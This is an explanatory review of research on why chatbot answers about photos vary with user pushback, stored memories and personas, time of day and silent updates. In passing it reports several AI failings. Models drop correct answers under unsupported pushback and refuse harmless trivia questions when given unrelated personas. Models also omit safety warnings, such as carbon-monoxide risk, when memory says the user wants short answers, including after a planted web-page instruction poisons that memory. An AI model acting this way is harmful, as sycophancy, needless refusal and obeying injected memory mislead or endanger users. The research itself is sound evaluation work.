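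How much weight a model should give a user's claim is still an open question, and the answer will depend on what the user can see that the model can't. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates *unsupported yielding*, in which a model gives up a correct answer although the user offers no new information, from *rational updating*, in which it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. A good model should have a low rate of unsupported yielding and a high rate of rational updating, and a tester can measure both. On the bookcase photo, "No, there are six" tests for unsupported yielding. To test for rational updating, the tester needs a photo that the model has miscounted and a useful remark, such as "Look behind the plant."

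### What else changes along with the pushback?

Benchmarks produce pushback from templates, fixed sentences with a gap for the answer, and two templates may differ in more ways than intended. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in SycEval, a widely cited text-only benchmark. SycEval had reported that models gave in more often when the objection came before their answer (61.75 per cent on mathematics questions) than when it came after (56.52 per cent).

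But the templates differed in content as well as timing. In the milder versions, the user named a wrong answer when objecting early, because the model had not yet given an answer to object to, but only asked whether the model was sure when objecting late. In the bookcase example, the early objection would be "I think it's six" and the late one "Are you sure?"

Gupta and colleagues added the missing case, a late objection that names an answer. They measured how often models adopted the answer the user had in mind, right or wrong. With the timing held constant, naming the answer raised that rate by 14.1 to 48.9 points across their five comparisons. When both the early and the late objection named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five comparisons, and the late objection was more effective. For Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions, it was more effective by 33.1 points.

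A second difference was the position of the instruction about the reply's format, such as "Reply with only the single letter." When the team moved this kind of instruction from the pushback to the original question, one small model gave in 19.0 percentage points more often and another 7.8 points less often on the same questions. The wording had also changed slightly, so the team repeated the test using identical wording in both places. This time, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 5.1 points less often after the move, and Qwen3-4B's rate hardly changed.

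The audit covers one benchmark and models of 3 to 8 billion weights, so it doesn't show that image benchmarks have the same faults, but it does suggest what to look for. All five kinds of pressure in *Talked Out of the Truth* present a wrong answer, so comparing them avoids the naming problem. The comparison between single-turn and multi-turn is harder to interpret because the multi-turn version changes the timing, puts the model's own reasoning in the context and asks the model to reconsider. Any of the three could have caused Claude's rise or Grok's fall.

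### How often would the answer have changed anyway?

Ordinary variation between runs can look like sycophancy. Suppose a chatbot has an 80 per cent chance of counting the shelves correctly in each of 1,000 photos. A tester asks once about each photo and keeps the 800 with correct answers. If the tester asks about those photos again in new conversations, without stating an opinion, about 160 of the answers will be wrong, a flip rate of 20 per cent without any sycophancy. These changes all go from right to wrong, as they would with sycophancy, because the tester discarded the photos on which the chatbot could have improved.

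As with changes to the image or the wording, the tester therefore needs to run a control by repeating the question without the opinion, and then subtract the control's flip rate. The control must otherwise match the test. For pushback, it must include the model's first answer, which a fresh conversation would lack, because a model tends to keep an earlier answer that is still in the conversation. Huang and Zhang replayed the same conversation, with the same first answer and the same request to answer again, and deleted only the user's line of pushback. Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed up to 26 per cent of its answers on arithmetic problems. Without the control, a tester would have attributed all of those changes to the user's opinion.

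Another useful control is to question the model's answer without suggesting a different one. In *Flattery in Motion* (2025), Zhou, Hendy and colleagues tested models on short videos and measured how often they gave up a correct answer. The average rate was 24.1 per cent after "Are you sure?" and 26.8 per cent after the user endorsed a wrong answer. Both rates are probably too high for current chatbots, because the team chose videos on which a model was easy to mislead and the models tested are now old. But the small gap between the rates suggests that much of the effect came from the doubt and not from the particular answer the user favoured.

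A tester needs both "Please answer again" and "Are you sure?" as controls, because the second hints that the answer was wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 correct answers about bookcases, 4 change after "Please answer again", 15 after "Are you sure?" and 24 after "I think there are six." Then ordinary variation accounts for 4 percentage points, the expressed doubt for another 11, and naming an answer for the remaining 9.

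Models can also rank differently under the two kinds of pressure. In Huang and Zhang's test on moral stories, GPT-5 mini moved 38.1 points when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, but only 4.7 when the user mildly questioned the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved 2.9 points in response to the stated opinion and 15.2 in response to the mild questioning. Across ten models, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated, so a single sycophancy score can't show which model is easier to sway.

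It also helps to record which option the model switches to. *Check My Work?* (2025), a text-only test with a control, found that most changed answers went to the option the student had mentioned, which random variation would not produce. This check fails on yes-or-no questions, where there is only one other answer. Choosing questions more strictly can reduce the problem. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) kept only questions that a model still answered correctly after the answer options were swapped, which removes some lucky guesses.

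Lucky guesses affect the pathology results in *Talked Out of the Truth*. Without pressure, the five models answered between 79 and 99 of the 150 yes-or-no questions correctly, and guessing would give about 75. Some of the correct answers that Islam and colleagues kept must therefore have been guesses, and a second guess would be wrong half the time. They compared each answer under pressure with one earlier answer rather than with a second run without pressure, so their rates include an unknown amount of variation that would have occurred without pressure.

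That variation can't explain the main result. It should produce about the same number of changed answers under every kind of pressure, because the questions are the same. In single-turn cases, GPT-5.4 Mini changed its answer 78.9 per cent of the time under the bare statement and 17.9 per cent under conviction. Even if every change under conviction was ordinary variation, the bare statement would still account for about 61 percentage points.

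## How does information about the user change the answer?

Users usually can't see what the chatbot has stored about them, unlike an opinion they have typed. Two people can therefore send the same photo and question without knowing that their requests differ.

### What can reach the model besides the question?

A product might not pass everything in this table to the model, and the company can change what it passes. So a tester should keep every item constant except the one being tested.

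| Information | How it could change an answer about a photo | How to keep it constant |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | A stored "likes short answers" cuts the description to one line | Switch memory off, or use an account with nothing stored |
| Custom instructions (standing requests that the user writes once) | "Always give a safe estimate" raises a count or a weight | Leave them empty |
| Name | It suggests a gender, an age or a country | Use the same account |
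| Language | The app's language affects units or the names of foods | Keep the question and the app in one language |
| Approximate location | Nearby places become more likely guesses | Test from one place |
| Earlier conversation | A previous photo or answer supplies context | Start a new conversation |
| File name | "23_cars.jpg" gives away the count | Give every file the same neutral name |
| Data embedded in the photo | Coordinates give away the place | Remove it from every file |

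OpenAI and Anthropic say that their models don't receive the data embedded in image files. A tester can check this by writing false coordinates into a copy of a photo and asking where it was taken. If the model's guess repeatedly moves to the false location, the app has passed the data on.

The user's location can affect the answer even if the file contains no location data. Suppose someone in Bristol uploads a photo of a brick terrace that could equally be in any of 20 British cities, and asks where it was taken. If the system prompt gives the user's location, and 60 per cent of the street photos people upload come from their own city, the model's best guess is Bristol, and such guesses will be right 60 per cent of the time. A user in Leeds who uploads the same file should get "Leeds". Both guesses are sensible, but a correct one is little evidence of how well the model can identify a city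 from a photo of a street.

Memory can also hold information from earlier pictures. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Personal Visual Memory from Explicit and Implicit Evidence* that most memory systems reduce an image to a generic caption, so a bookcase with a sloping shelf may be stored only as "a wooden bookcase". Their own system stores more, including facts about the user that it infers from a picture while the conversation is about something else. With such a system, a wheelchair in the background of one photo could affect the answer about the next.

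### Irrelevant facts about the person asking

A fact about the user can change an answer even when it is irrelevant to the question. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with text-only questions that have one correct answer for everybody. They put a short self-description, or persona, before each question. Some personas matched the topic, and they drew others at random from a large collection of invented people, such as an aspiring shipbroker. The table shows accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical yes/no/maybe questions.

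| Model | No persona | Persona fits the topic | Unrelated persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.2% | 47.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45.0% | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2% | 55.0% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 48.0% | 46.3% | 39.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4% | 50.8% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1% | 47.8% | 41.8% |

Ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the last column. The team used McNemar's test, which compares how many answers went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right. Repeating a request should produce about as many changes in each direction. With an unrelated persona, significantly more answers got worse than got better for all six models.

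The effect depended heavily on the questions. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Claude 3 Sonnet's score fell from 87.6 to 60.0 per cent with an unrelated persona, but no other model lost more than about 1 point.

Many of the errors were refusals. The team examined 2,000 cases in which a model answered correctly only with the unrelated persona or only without it. In 868, the model claimed not to know something. In 206, it declined to answer because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. One model wouldn't tell a Colombian swimmer who invented the hovercraft. When a safecracker asked which country calls its parliament the "Vouli", another model treated the question as a request for help with a crime. In 35 cases, the model answered as if it were the user. For example, it told an orthodontist that its knowledge was focused on dentistry and that it couldn't name a river.

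An unrelated persona changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, by 22 per cent of its original value. Adding a general instruction to be objective reduced that change to 0.3 per cent. All the figures above come from tests that used this instruction, so the effect might be larger in an app without one. But the models are old, and the refusals look like the kind of mistake that newer models make less often.

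### One person, six descriptions

How the model learns about the user also affects its answers. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) conveyed the same gender, ethnicity or age in six ways. Four used a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two used an earlier conversation, written by either a real person or a language model. They collected 10.5 million answers from seven older models to text-only questions, such as whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for and who was at fault in a quarrel.

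In one example, a model answered "yes" to a health question when it knew nothing about the user. When the user wrote "I am" followed by a gender, it answered "no" for all three genders in the test. When it had only a name, it answered "yes" for men and "no" for the others. After an earlier conversation, it answered "yes" for everyone. A tester would find a difference between men and women only by using names.

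The team made 24 comparisons for each method, across eight tasks and three characteristics. A name in the system prompt produced a significant difference between groups in only one. At their 1 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a fifth of the time if the comparisons were independent ($1 - 0.99^{24} \approx 0.21$). An explicit statement in the user's message produced a significant difference in 20 of the 24, and a real person's earlier conversation did so in 9.

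In the quarrels and in a political writing task, the difference between Black and White users also reversed depending on whether their ethnicity came from an explicit statement or from an earlier conversation. The models advised older users to ask for up to $5,000 more in salary, but only when the prompt stated their age.

Weeber and colleagues think that a model treats an explicit statement as a request to tailor the answer, and that information in the user's message has more influence because it comes later. The second explanation is less certain, because earlier work by Neumann and colleagues found more bias when the information was in the system prompt. The differences were often small. Average answers under the six methods correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, and with millions of answers even a slight difference is statistically significant.

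If changing the account name doesn't change a chatbot's answers about a photo, that is only weak evidence that other information about the user won't. The chatbot might still answer differently if the message includes "I'm 70" or if the user has talked with it about grandchildren for a month.

### What a stored preference leaves out

Saved memories often include preferences, which can affect answers more than identity does. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five inexpensive recent models on 100 everyday decisions, again in text only. Each scenario had two or three critical items, information that could change the decision or protect the user. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a portable generator to keep it out of the rain, and a good answer has to warn about carbon monoxide.

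Cahyono put the memory in the system prompt as a list and changed only its contents. An item counted as missing only if two other models both judged it absent. The table gives the share of answers that missed at least one critical item. For the last column, the model had earlier summarised a web page with an instruction for AI assistants to remember that the user wanted very short answers without warnings.

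| Model | Relevant facts only | Plus "Prefers short, simple answers" | After the planted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 84% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 3% |

Gemini first answered the question about the generator in 333 words, including a clear warning. After a line was added saying that the user preferred short answers, it replied only "Under an eave or awning." When the user had stated this preference, between 78 and 96 per cent of the answers that omitted a critical item gave no sign of the omission.

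Most of this effect came from differences in answer length. Across all five models, answers written with a stored preference or trait missed a critical item 14 percentage points more often than answers written without one, but only 3 points more often when the answers were equally long. A short answer still had room for the warning, since Gemini also wrote a 23-word answer that told the user to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors.

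Facts about identity had little effect by comparison. Cahyono added a line saying that the user spoke English as a second language, had left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia. The largest increase was 8 points, for Gemini when the user was described as a second-language speaker, and most of the others were too small to distinguish from zero. This part of the test had only one answer per scenario, so it could easily have missed an effect of a few points.

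Cahyono's results seem to conflict with those of Akpinar and colleagues, but Akpinar's team put the persona in the user's message, used older models and scored whether the answer was correct. Cahyono put the persona in a list of memories and scored whether the answer was complete. Weeber and colleagues' work suggests that the persona's position alone could explain some of the difference in results.

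The amount of memory also mattered, at least for one model. Adding 18 ordinary dated entries, none of which stated a preference, raised Gemini's rate from 16 to 40 per cent. A tester who compares an account full of memories with an empty one may therefore be measuring the effect of extra text. A better control is an account with irrelevant memories of the same total length.

A language model wrote the study's scenarios, and the only human who reviewed them, Cahyono, is not an expert in the 25 subjects they cover. The simulated assistants saved notes after every session, whereas a real product may be more selective. When another model played the user and made a plan from each answer, 22 per cent of the plans were harmful or uninformed with the short-answer preference and 20 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. People may be worse than that model at working out what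 a short answer leaves out, but nobody has tested this.

### Does a model agree more with someone it knows?

A stored profile can also make a model more agreeable, even if the user's message doesn't press for agreement. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real interactions from 38 people and used them as context. They measured how readily a model affirmed the user separately from how far its answers reflected the user's viewpoint. Affirmation tended to rise with context, and rose most with a memory profile. Answers reflected the user's viewpoint more only when the model could work out that viewpoint from the context.

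Agreement is not always an error, as the previous section explained. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, in which the model goes along with a claim it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. The earlier study used real people's conversations, but they wrote 3,298 text-only messages to suit 953 invented people. They gave the messages to 14 models, with and without a paragraph describing the person. An automated grader scored the answers, and in a sample it matched the majority of three human labellers 92 per cent of the time.

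Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile changed the rate very little, so the presence of a profile alone doesn't explain the increase. Random variation is also unlikely to explain it, because it would have raised the rate for some models and lowered it for others.

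The total increase fell to 2.4 points when the team placed a long conversation, about 32,000 tokens of mathematics, science and coding questions, between the profile and the message. Those questions alone lowered the rate by 1.5 points, so the profile still added 3.9. Long conversations with personal content raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points without any profile, even when they came from a different person. Starting a new conversation removes the effect of the old one, but it also moves any stored profile closer to the question, where the profile has the most influence.

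The messages were designed to push a model toward agreeing with a particular person, so the 7 points measure sensitivity, not how often this happens in normal use. None of these experiments included a picture, but something similar might happen with one. For example, a model may be less likely to mention the sloping shelf in the previous section's bookcase if its memory records that the user is a proud amateur carpenter.

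### Personas and pictures

Most of the experiments with images give the model a role, such as "You are a professional chef", rather than telling it that the user is one. They show how much a description of a person can change an answer about a picture, but they show only indirectly how a chatbot adapts its answers to its users.

*Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (Farzulla, 2026) directly compares the effect of a role with the effects of wording and repetition. The experiment used 48 photos and four roles: an adult observer, a chef, a security professional and a wheelchair user. Each request asked for three visible objects, in order of relevance, and a use for each. Combining the four roles with two wordings and two seeds gave 16 requests per photo, or 768 for each of two small open models.

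Farzulla converted the answers into vectors that represent their meaning and measured the cosine distance between them, which is 0 for identical answers and near 1 for answers with little in common.

| What changed | Qwen3.5-9B | LLaVA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.315 | 0.284 |
| Wording | 0.300 | 0.311 |
| Seed | 0.295 | 0.341 |
| Photo | 0.861 | 0.859 |

Qwen's answers changed slightly more when the role changed than when the wording did, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference (−0.0003 to 0.0295) just included zero. When the answers were converted into vectors a second way, the whole interval was just above zero. LLaVA's answers changed less with the role than with the wording. For both models, changing the photo had by far the largest effect.

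Shared seeds may be one reason why answers for two roles could differ less than answers from two runs with the same role. Whenever Farzulla compared two roles, both requests had the same seed, so the software may have drawn the same random numbers for both. That could keep the two answers closer together than answers from two independent runs. The comparison between role and wording is fairer because those pairs also shared a seed.

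Farzulla had earlier made a much stronger claim, that more than 90 per cent of a model's description of a scene depended on the role. The claim was based on the low overlap between the words in different answers, which averaged 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. Farzulla later rechecked the data and found that 363 of 3,213 answers listed no objects, 307 of them from the chef role. The old prompts had restricted each role to certain kinds of object, so an empty list may sometimes have been a correct answer to a question about cooking. But the software counted every comparison with an empty list as complete disagreement, which affected 22 per cent of comparisons.

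Leaving out the empty answers raised the average overlap only to 0.121. But low overlap is weak evidence that two answers differ in meaning, because this measure treats "couch" and "sofa" as different objects. The earlier study had a baseline for random variation, but its prompts changed the question along with the role, so it couldn't isolate the effect of the role. Farzulla withdrew the claim and ran the new experiment, which gave every role the same task.

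The new experiment is small. It excluded every photo for which any of the 16 answers was unusable, which left 37 photos for Qwen and 32 for LLaVA. Larger models may respond more to a persona. *Persona Lenses* (Shin, 2026) asked models to simulate where a particular user would look on a web page. The 32-billion-weight Qwen3-VL distinguished between two personas from the prompt alone, while smaller models needed extra help.

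### Does a description change what the model sees?

*Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) tested whether describing a change to a picture can substitute for making it. The test used photos of single objects at eight levels of blur. Each of 14 models saw either the blurred photo or the sharp photo with a statement that the model's eyesight was poor enough to produce the same blur.

Blurring the photo lowered every model's accuracy, and seven models lost as much accuracy as people did. Describing the blur had no effect on any of them. At the strongest blur, people looking at the photos did no better than chance, while models that had only read the description still named 84 to 98 per cent of the objects.

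Chen also examined the internals of several open models. In four of them, the probability of the correct object was about 0.95 with or without the description, but it fell to between 0.05 and 0.10 when the photo was heavily blurred. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' finding that a question can change the vectors that represent a picture. Their questions told the model which object to attend to, whereas a statement about eyesight doesn't remove any detail from the image.

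A persona can still change an answer if the model has learned how such a person is expected to answer. Chen gave three recent commercial models sentences in clear print, stated a print size for each sentence and described a reader with low vision. For 50 of 56 readers, Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped reading within one line of where the eyesight stated in the prompt would predict. Every sentence was equally legible, so Gemini was following the stated numbers. A description of a young adult also raised the effect of optical illusions on Gemini's answers from 20 to 84 per cent of the effect in people, but hardly changed the other two models' answers.

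Chen counts the blur result as a failure because the aim was to test whether models could replace people in user studies. For someone with low vision who asks a chatbot to read a sign, the same behaviour is right, because the user's eyesight should not affect how well the model reads. But a model might confuse the user with itself, as a few did in the tests by Akpinar and colleagues, and claim that it can't read the sign either.

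### When should the answer depend on the user?

Akpinar and colleagues suggest that a model may adapt the phrasing and difficulty of an answer to the user but should keep the facts the same. This rule works for questions with one correct answer. If two people ask how many cars are in the same photo, and one is told 23 and the other 21 because the chatbot has different stored memories about them, at least one answer is wrong.

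When a question is also about the user, the same image can call for different answers. Suppose someone uploads a photo of a café entrance with three steps and asks, "Can I get in here?" If the chatbot's memory records that they use a wheelchair, the useful answer is "Not through this door, unless there is a ramp." A user who can climb the steps should get a plain "Yes."

A tester has to decide whether information about the user changes the correct answer, which is sometimes hard. Weeber and colleagues treated differences in medical advice between men and women as unwanted, but acknowledged that some may be justified. Extreme tiredness with nausea is a common sign of a heart attack in women, so a model may be right to send more women than men with those symptoms to a doctor.

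Remembered facts can also be irrelevant to the new picture. *Contextualized Visual Personalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for a model to describe the new image first and then add only the memories that apply to it. In one example, the model recognises Pino, whose name it remembers, and mentions that Pino is now indoors. The model should ignore any remembered object that isn't in the picture.

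Cahyono tested a similar separation on text. The model first listed what the user had to know, using the question and relevant facts such as the attached garage, but without seeing the user's traits and preferences. It then wrote a short answer that had to include those points. When the memory described an anxious user who liked short answers, and the user also asked the model to keep it simple, this two-step method cut the share of answers missing a critical item from 68 to 44 per cent for Gemini and from 47 to 19 per cent for DeepSeek. Just telling the models not to leave out anything important cut the share only to 58 and 31 per cent, respectively.

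## Does it matter when the question is asked?

An answer may change from one day to the next even if the account, photo and wording stay the same. The time of asking can affect the answer only through something that changes over time, such as server load, the model version or the text the provider adds to the request.

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot to count the cars in the same 100 photos every day, and it usually gets about 70 right. Four effects of time would look different in a plot of the daily scores:

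| Effect | What the plot shows | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Scores rise and fall at a fixed interval, such as a dip every Monday | Busy and quiet periods on the servers |
| Drift | A slow slope, say from 70 to 64 over three months | The provider moves requests to a new version a few at a time |
| Step | About 70 until one day, about 64 from the next | An update for everyone at once |
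| Changed input | Scores change only where the new text matters, and recover if the tester restores the old text | A new date in the system prompt, or new search results |

The line will be uneven even if none of these causes is present. Suppose the chatbot always counts 50 of the photos correctly, always miscounts 10, and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. Its daily score then has a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the scores on two days will differ by 5 points or more nearly a third of the time.

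The testing schedule also limits what a tester can find. Someone who runs the test at 9 a.m. every day can't detect a daily cycle, because every score comes from the same point in that cycle.

### A three-month search for cycles

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, looked for cycles by sending the same physics problem to one dated snapshot of GPT-4o ten times every three hours. They did this from 5 August to 31 October 2025, at a temperature of 1. The problem, from the German Physics Olympiad, asked how long two batteries could power two bulbs in four different circuits. It was text only, so the study provides no direct evidence about images. The model earned 0.25 points for each of the four options it judged correctly. Its 6,930 answers averaged 0.632 points, with a standard deviation of 0.260.

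The scores showed no significant drift. The pair then used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into waves of different lengths. Six waves passed their test of significance, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. They calculate that these waves explain 20.3 per cent of the variance in the ten-answer averages and together produce a swing of 0.139 from peak to trough. They interpret the waves as a daily rhythm that changes over the week.

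However, random sampling alone would make the averages vary almost exactly as much as they did. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.260, averages of ten independent answers should have one of

$$\frac{0.260}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.082$$

If cycles made up a fifth of the variance, the averages should have had a standard deviation of about 0.091. With almost 700 averages, chance would rarely move that figure by more than 0.005. The observed standard deviation was 0.083, which leaves little variance for cycles to explain.

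The individual waves are also small, with reported amplitudes (the distance from the middle of a wave to its peak) between 0.014 and 0.017, about a fifth of the scatter from sampling. They could still be real, because a long series can reveal a wave much smaller than its noise. The study's method for deciding which waves were real is a bigger problem.

To set a threshold, Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled the series 1,000 times, which destroys any cycle, and recalculated the strength of every wave each time. They counted a wave as significant if it was stronger in the real data than in 95 per cent of the shuffled series. They tested about 87 frequencies this way and did not correct for the number of tests. Noise alone would therefore produce about four significant waves on average ($0.05 \times 87 \approx 4.4$). If the tests were independent, it would produce six or more about a quarter of the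 time.

The 20.3 per cent figure is the combined strength of only the waves that passed, so chance findings count as explained variance. Four chance waves of the reported size would appear to explain about 13 per cent of the variance.

The periods only partly fit the theory. The analysis found no peak at 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff argue that a daily rhythm whose shape changes over the week would instead produce waves of about 21 and 28 hours. The 21-hour wave fits well, but the other is at 30.9 hours rather than 28. They match the 9.6-hour wave to an expected one at 9.2 hours, but the 9.2 seems to be a mistake, because their formula gives $24/(2 + 1/7) = 11.2$ hours.

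The swing of 0.139 is also an extreme, because it is the distance between the highest and lowest points that the six waves combined reach over a long period, when several line up. With the reported amplitudes, the combined wave is typically only about 0.026 from the average.

Tschisgale and Wulff suggest server load as the cause, but they had no data on it. They propose that providers may save computing power at busy times by shortening prompts or using a compressed version of the model, which could make answers worse. They are cautious about this explanation because an old snapshot may run on its own servers. The weekly pattern also fits it poorly, since scores were about as low on Sundays as on Mondays, although people use chatbots less at weekends.

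GPT-4o could still have had a small cycle hidden in the data. To confirm it, researchers would have to predict its period and timing before looking for it in new data.

### What larger tests found

No direct replication seems to exist, but Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran a broader check in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they put questions from nine text benchmarks to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, through both the chatbot websites and the API. For 50,173 answers with a recorded time, they compared answers to the same question at different hours and on different weekdays.

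The hour of the day explained at most 0.11 per cent of the variance in correctness for any system, and the weekday at most 0.04 per cent. These figures may overstate the effect, because adding a separate term for every hour improves the fit a little by chance. For a system that gets 80 per cent of answers right, 0.11 per cent would mean that the hourly averages have a standard deviation of at most about 1.3 percentage points.

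These percentages are shares of the variance in single answers, whereas the 20.3 per cent in the GPT-4o study is a share of the variance in averages of ten answers. Averaging removes most of the random variation, so any cycle accounts for a larger share of what is left. The GPT-4o waves would explain about 2 per cent of the variance in single answers, which is still almost 20 times the highest figure for the hour of the day in the larger study.

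But Wang and colleagues usually finished each benchmark within a week, so they could easily have missed a weekly cycle. They also averaged over many questions, some so easy that the answers hardly ever changed. A cycle that affects only hard questions would look smaller in their data than in a test built on one moderately hard problem.

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, compared how much models' answers varied within a day and between days. He gave 70 text-only prompts about blood glucose meters to seven commercial models, each through two services, such as Anthropic's and Amazon's. For each prompt, the model had to label a requirement as satisfied, not satisfied or impossible to determine. Each of the 14 combinations of model and service received every prompt five times a day for two days.

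In 13 of the 14 deployments, the labels differed no more between the two days than within one. The exception was Gemini 3.8 Flash through one of its two routes, although it behaved similarly through both. Its labels were the same in all five runs on each day, so a one-day test would have found them perfectly repeatable, but one label changed overnight through one route and two through the other. The chance that two of its full outputs differed rose from between 1 and 9 per cent within a day to between 18 and 52 per cent across days. The model's name had not changed. This looks more like a sudden shift than random variation, although two days of data can't show whether it lasted.

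Suzuki also checked whether it matters if a request arrives soon after a similar one. Providers often save and reuse the work done on the beginning of a prompt, which is called prompt caching. Caching made no difference to the variation through the OpenAI routes, and he found a link only through Google's Gemini API.

### Do chatbots get worse at busy hours?

Many users believe that the time of day affects a chatbot's answers. tianpan.co's *Time-of-Day Quality Drift* (2026) describes how this could happen in a product built on a model. When responses slow down in the morning rush, the product may switch to a weaker model, shorten the input or cut the answer off. The reply still reads well, so a simple quality check may miss the drop in quality.

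A load test suggests that heavy traffic first delays answers. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a server handled either 8 or 56 requests at once. With 56 requests, the share of reasoning answers that were valid and arrived in time fell from about 79 per cent to 1.4 per cent. But apart from one answer that reached its length limit, none was invalid, refused or lost. Answers without long reasoning still met the deadline, though their average waiting time rose from 2.6 to 14 seconds.

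A model can perform equally well all day while the product around it gets worse at certain times, if the product stops waiting and substitutes something else. Load can also change an answer through batch size and rounding, but there is no obvious reason why those changes should usually make it worse. Wang and colleagues included the chatbot websites in their study, so they would have detected some of these product effects, but they found almost no association with the hour. That is fairly good evidence against large daily swings in those systems, but it doesn't rule out a short failure on a particularly busy morning.

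### Daily scores that change the ranking

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tests for changes from day to day. It has about 105 short tasks in 11 groups, seven of which use images. The tasks include identifying birds, reading a transit map and counting the clothes in a wardrobe. The team runs most models every day and some expensive ones less often, and gives each model one attempt at each task.

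Between 17 and 31 August 2026, the models' scores changed enough to alter their ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 17 August but lower on 23 and 26 August. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 also swapped places repeatedly. The team suggest that models may improve and degrade after release.

Chance could easily produce such swaps. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73 per cent over the period and GPT-5.5 averaged 72. Suppose each model has 20 tasks out of 105 that it gets right half the time, and its other results never change. Each daily score would then have a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the weaker model would come out ahead on about a third of days. With only ten such tasks per model, the weaker model would still lead on about a quarter of days.

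The scoring makes the results more volatile, because each group has equal weight regardless of its size. The smallest group has five questions, so one changed answer there moves the total by 1.8 points, more than the gap between the top two models. The largest daily fluctuations came from two DeepSeek models that can't process images and so answered only the four text groups of questions. For them, one changed answer in the smallest group moves the total by 5 points.

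The questions in that group are about the model itself and its situation. One of them is "What date is it today?" The correct answer changes every day, and a model without search or a date in its prompt can only guess.

A single rise or fall in a score can be due to chance. In a trial run in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's score peaked on the 26th and fell the next day. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest a connection with a change to the model that OpenAI announced on 29 July. But a score usually falls after a record high, because a record is partly luck. The announcement was also about improvements, which are an unlikely cause of a decline.

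The team could check how much of the change in scores is due to chance by running the whole benchmark several times in one night. If scores varied as much within a night as between nights, the team wouldn't need to explain the changes from night to night. A full run costs about $50, so three would cost about $150.

Such a check still wouldn't show whether models perform worse at busy hours, because the benchmark always starts at 2 a.m. Eastern time. tianpan.co (2026) criticises night-time testing in general because it samples the calmest part of the week. The benchmark also counts any answer that takes more than five minutes as a failure, as happened on 8 per cent of Kimi K2.6's tasks. If the team ran the tests in the afternoon, heavier traffic could lower such a model's score even if its eventual answers would have been the same.

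### When the request contains today's date

Some answers should change with the date. Suppose a driver photographs a sign that bans parking from Monday to Saturday and asks, "Can I park here today?" The correct answer is no on Saturday and yes on Sunday. If the system prompt doesn't give the date, the chatbot should explain the rule.

The date in a prompt could affect how a model answers a question about an image, even when the date should make no difference, as when counting the cars in a photo. In December 2023, some users suggested that GPT-4 had become lazy because its prompt gave a December date and it had learned from its training text that people do less work before the holidays. Informal tests at the time gave conflicting results and mostly compared the length of answers, which is a poor measure of quality. None of the tests described in this section varied the date in a question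 about an image.

A developer can test the idea without waiting for December by sending requests that say "Today is 1 June" and "Today is 1 December" in turn, within the same hour and with many runs of each. Any difference that persists across the runs must come from the written date, because the servers and the model version are the same for both. *Fake Date Tests*, by Eliseev and Seleznev, uses false dates to check whether a language model's accuracy in forecasting past inflation or growth is a reliable guide to its accuracy on the future. Economists often test models on such past forecasts, although the models may have seen the real figures in training.

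Web search is harder to control because the tester can't choose which pages the model receives or when they change. If someone uploads a photo of a café and asks when it closes, the answer may change because the café has updated its website or because the search returned an old review first. Search results can also differ between two runs a minute apart, so their effect on the answer doesn't always look like an effect of time.

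Wang and colleagues switched off search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. In Gemini they could only add an instruction not to search, which a model may ignore. If a tester wants to include search in the measurement, the best option is to save the pages each answer cites. The tester can later give the model those pages with search switched off and check whether it gives the same answer.

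## How can the model change without notice, and how is a change detected?

If someone repeats an image test after a month and gets different answers, the chatbot may have changed, even if its name is the same. A *silent update* is a change to the model or how it is served that alters its behaviour without notice to users. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) include changes to the software around the model, such as its instructions and filters, because these can alter answers while the weights stay the same. The table shows what a provider can change without changing the chatbot's name, with the car park photo as the example.

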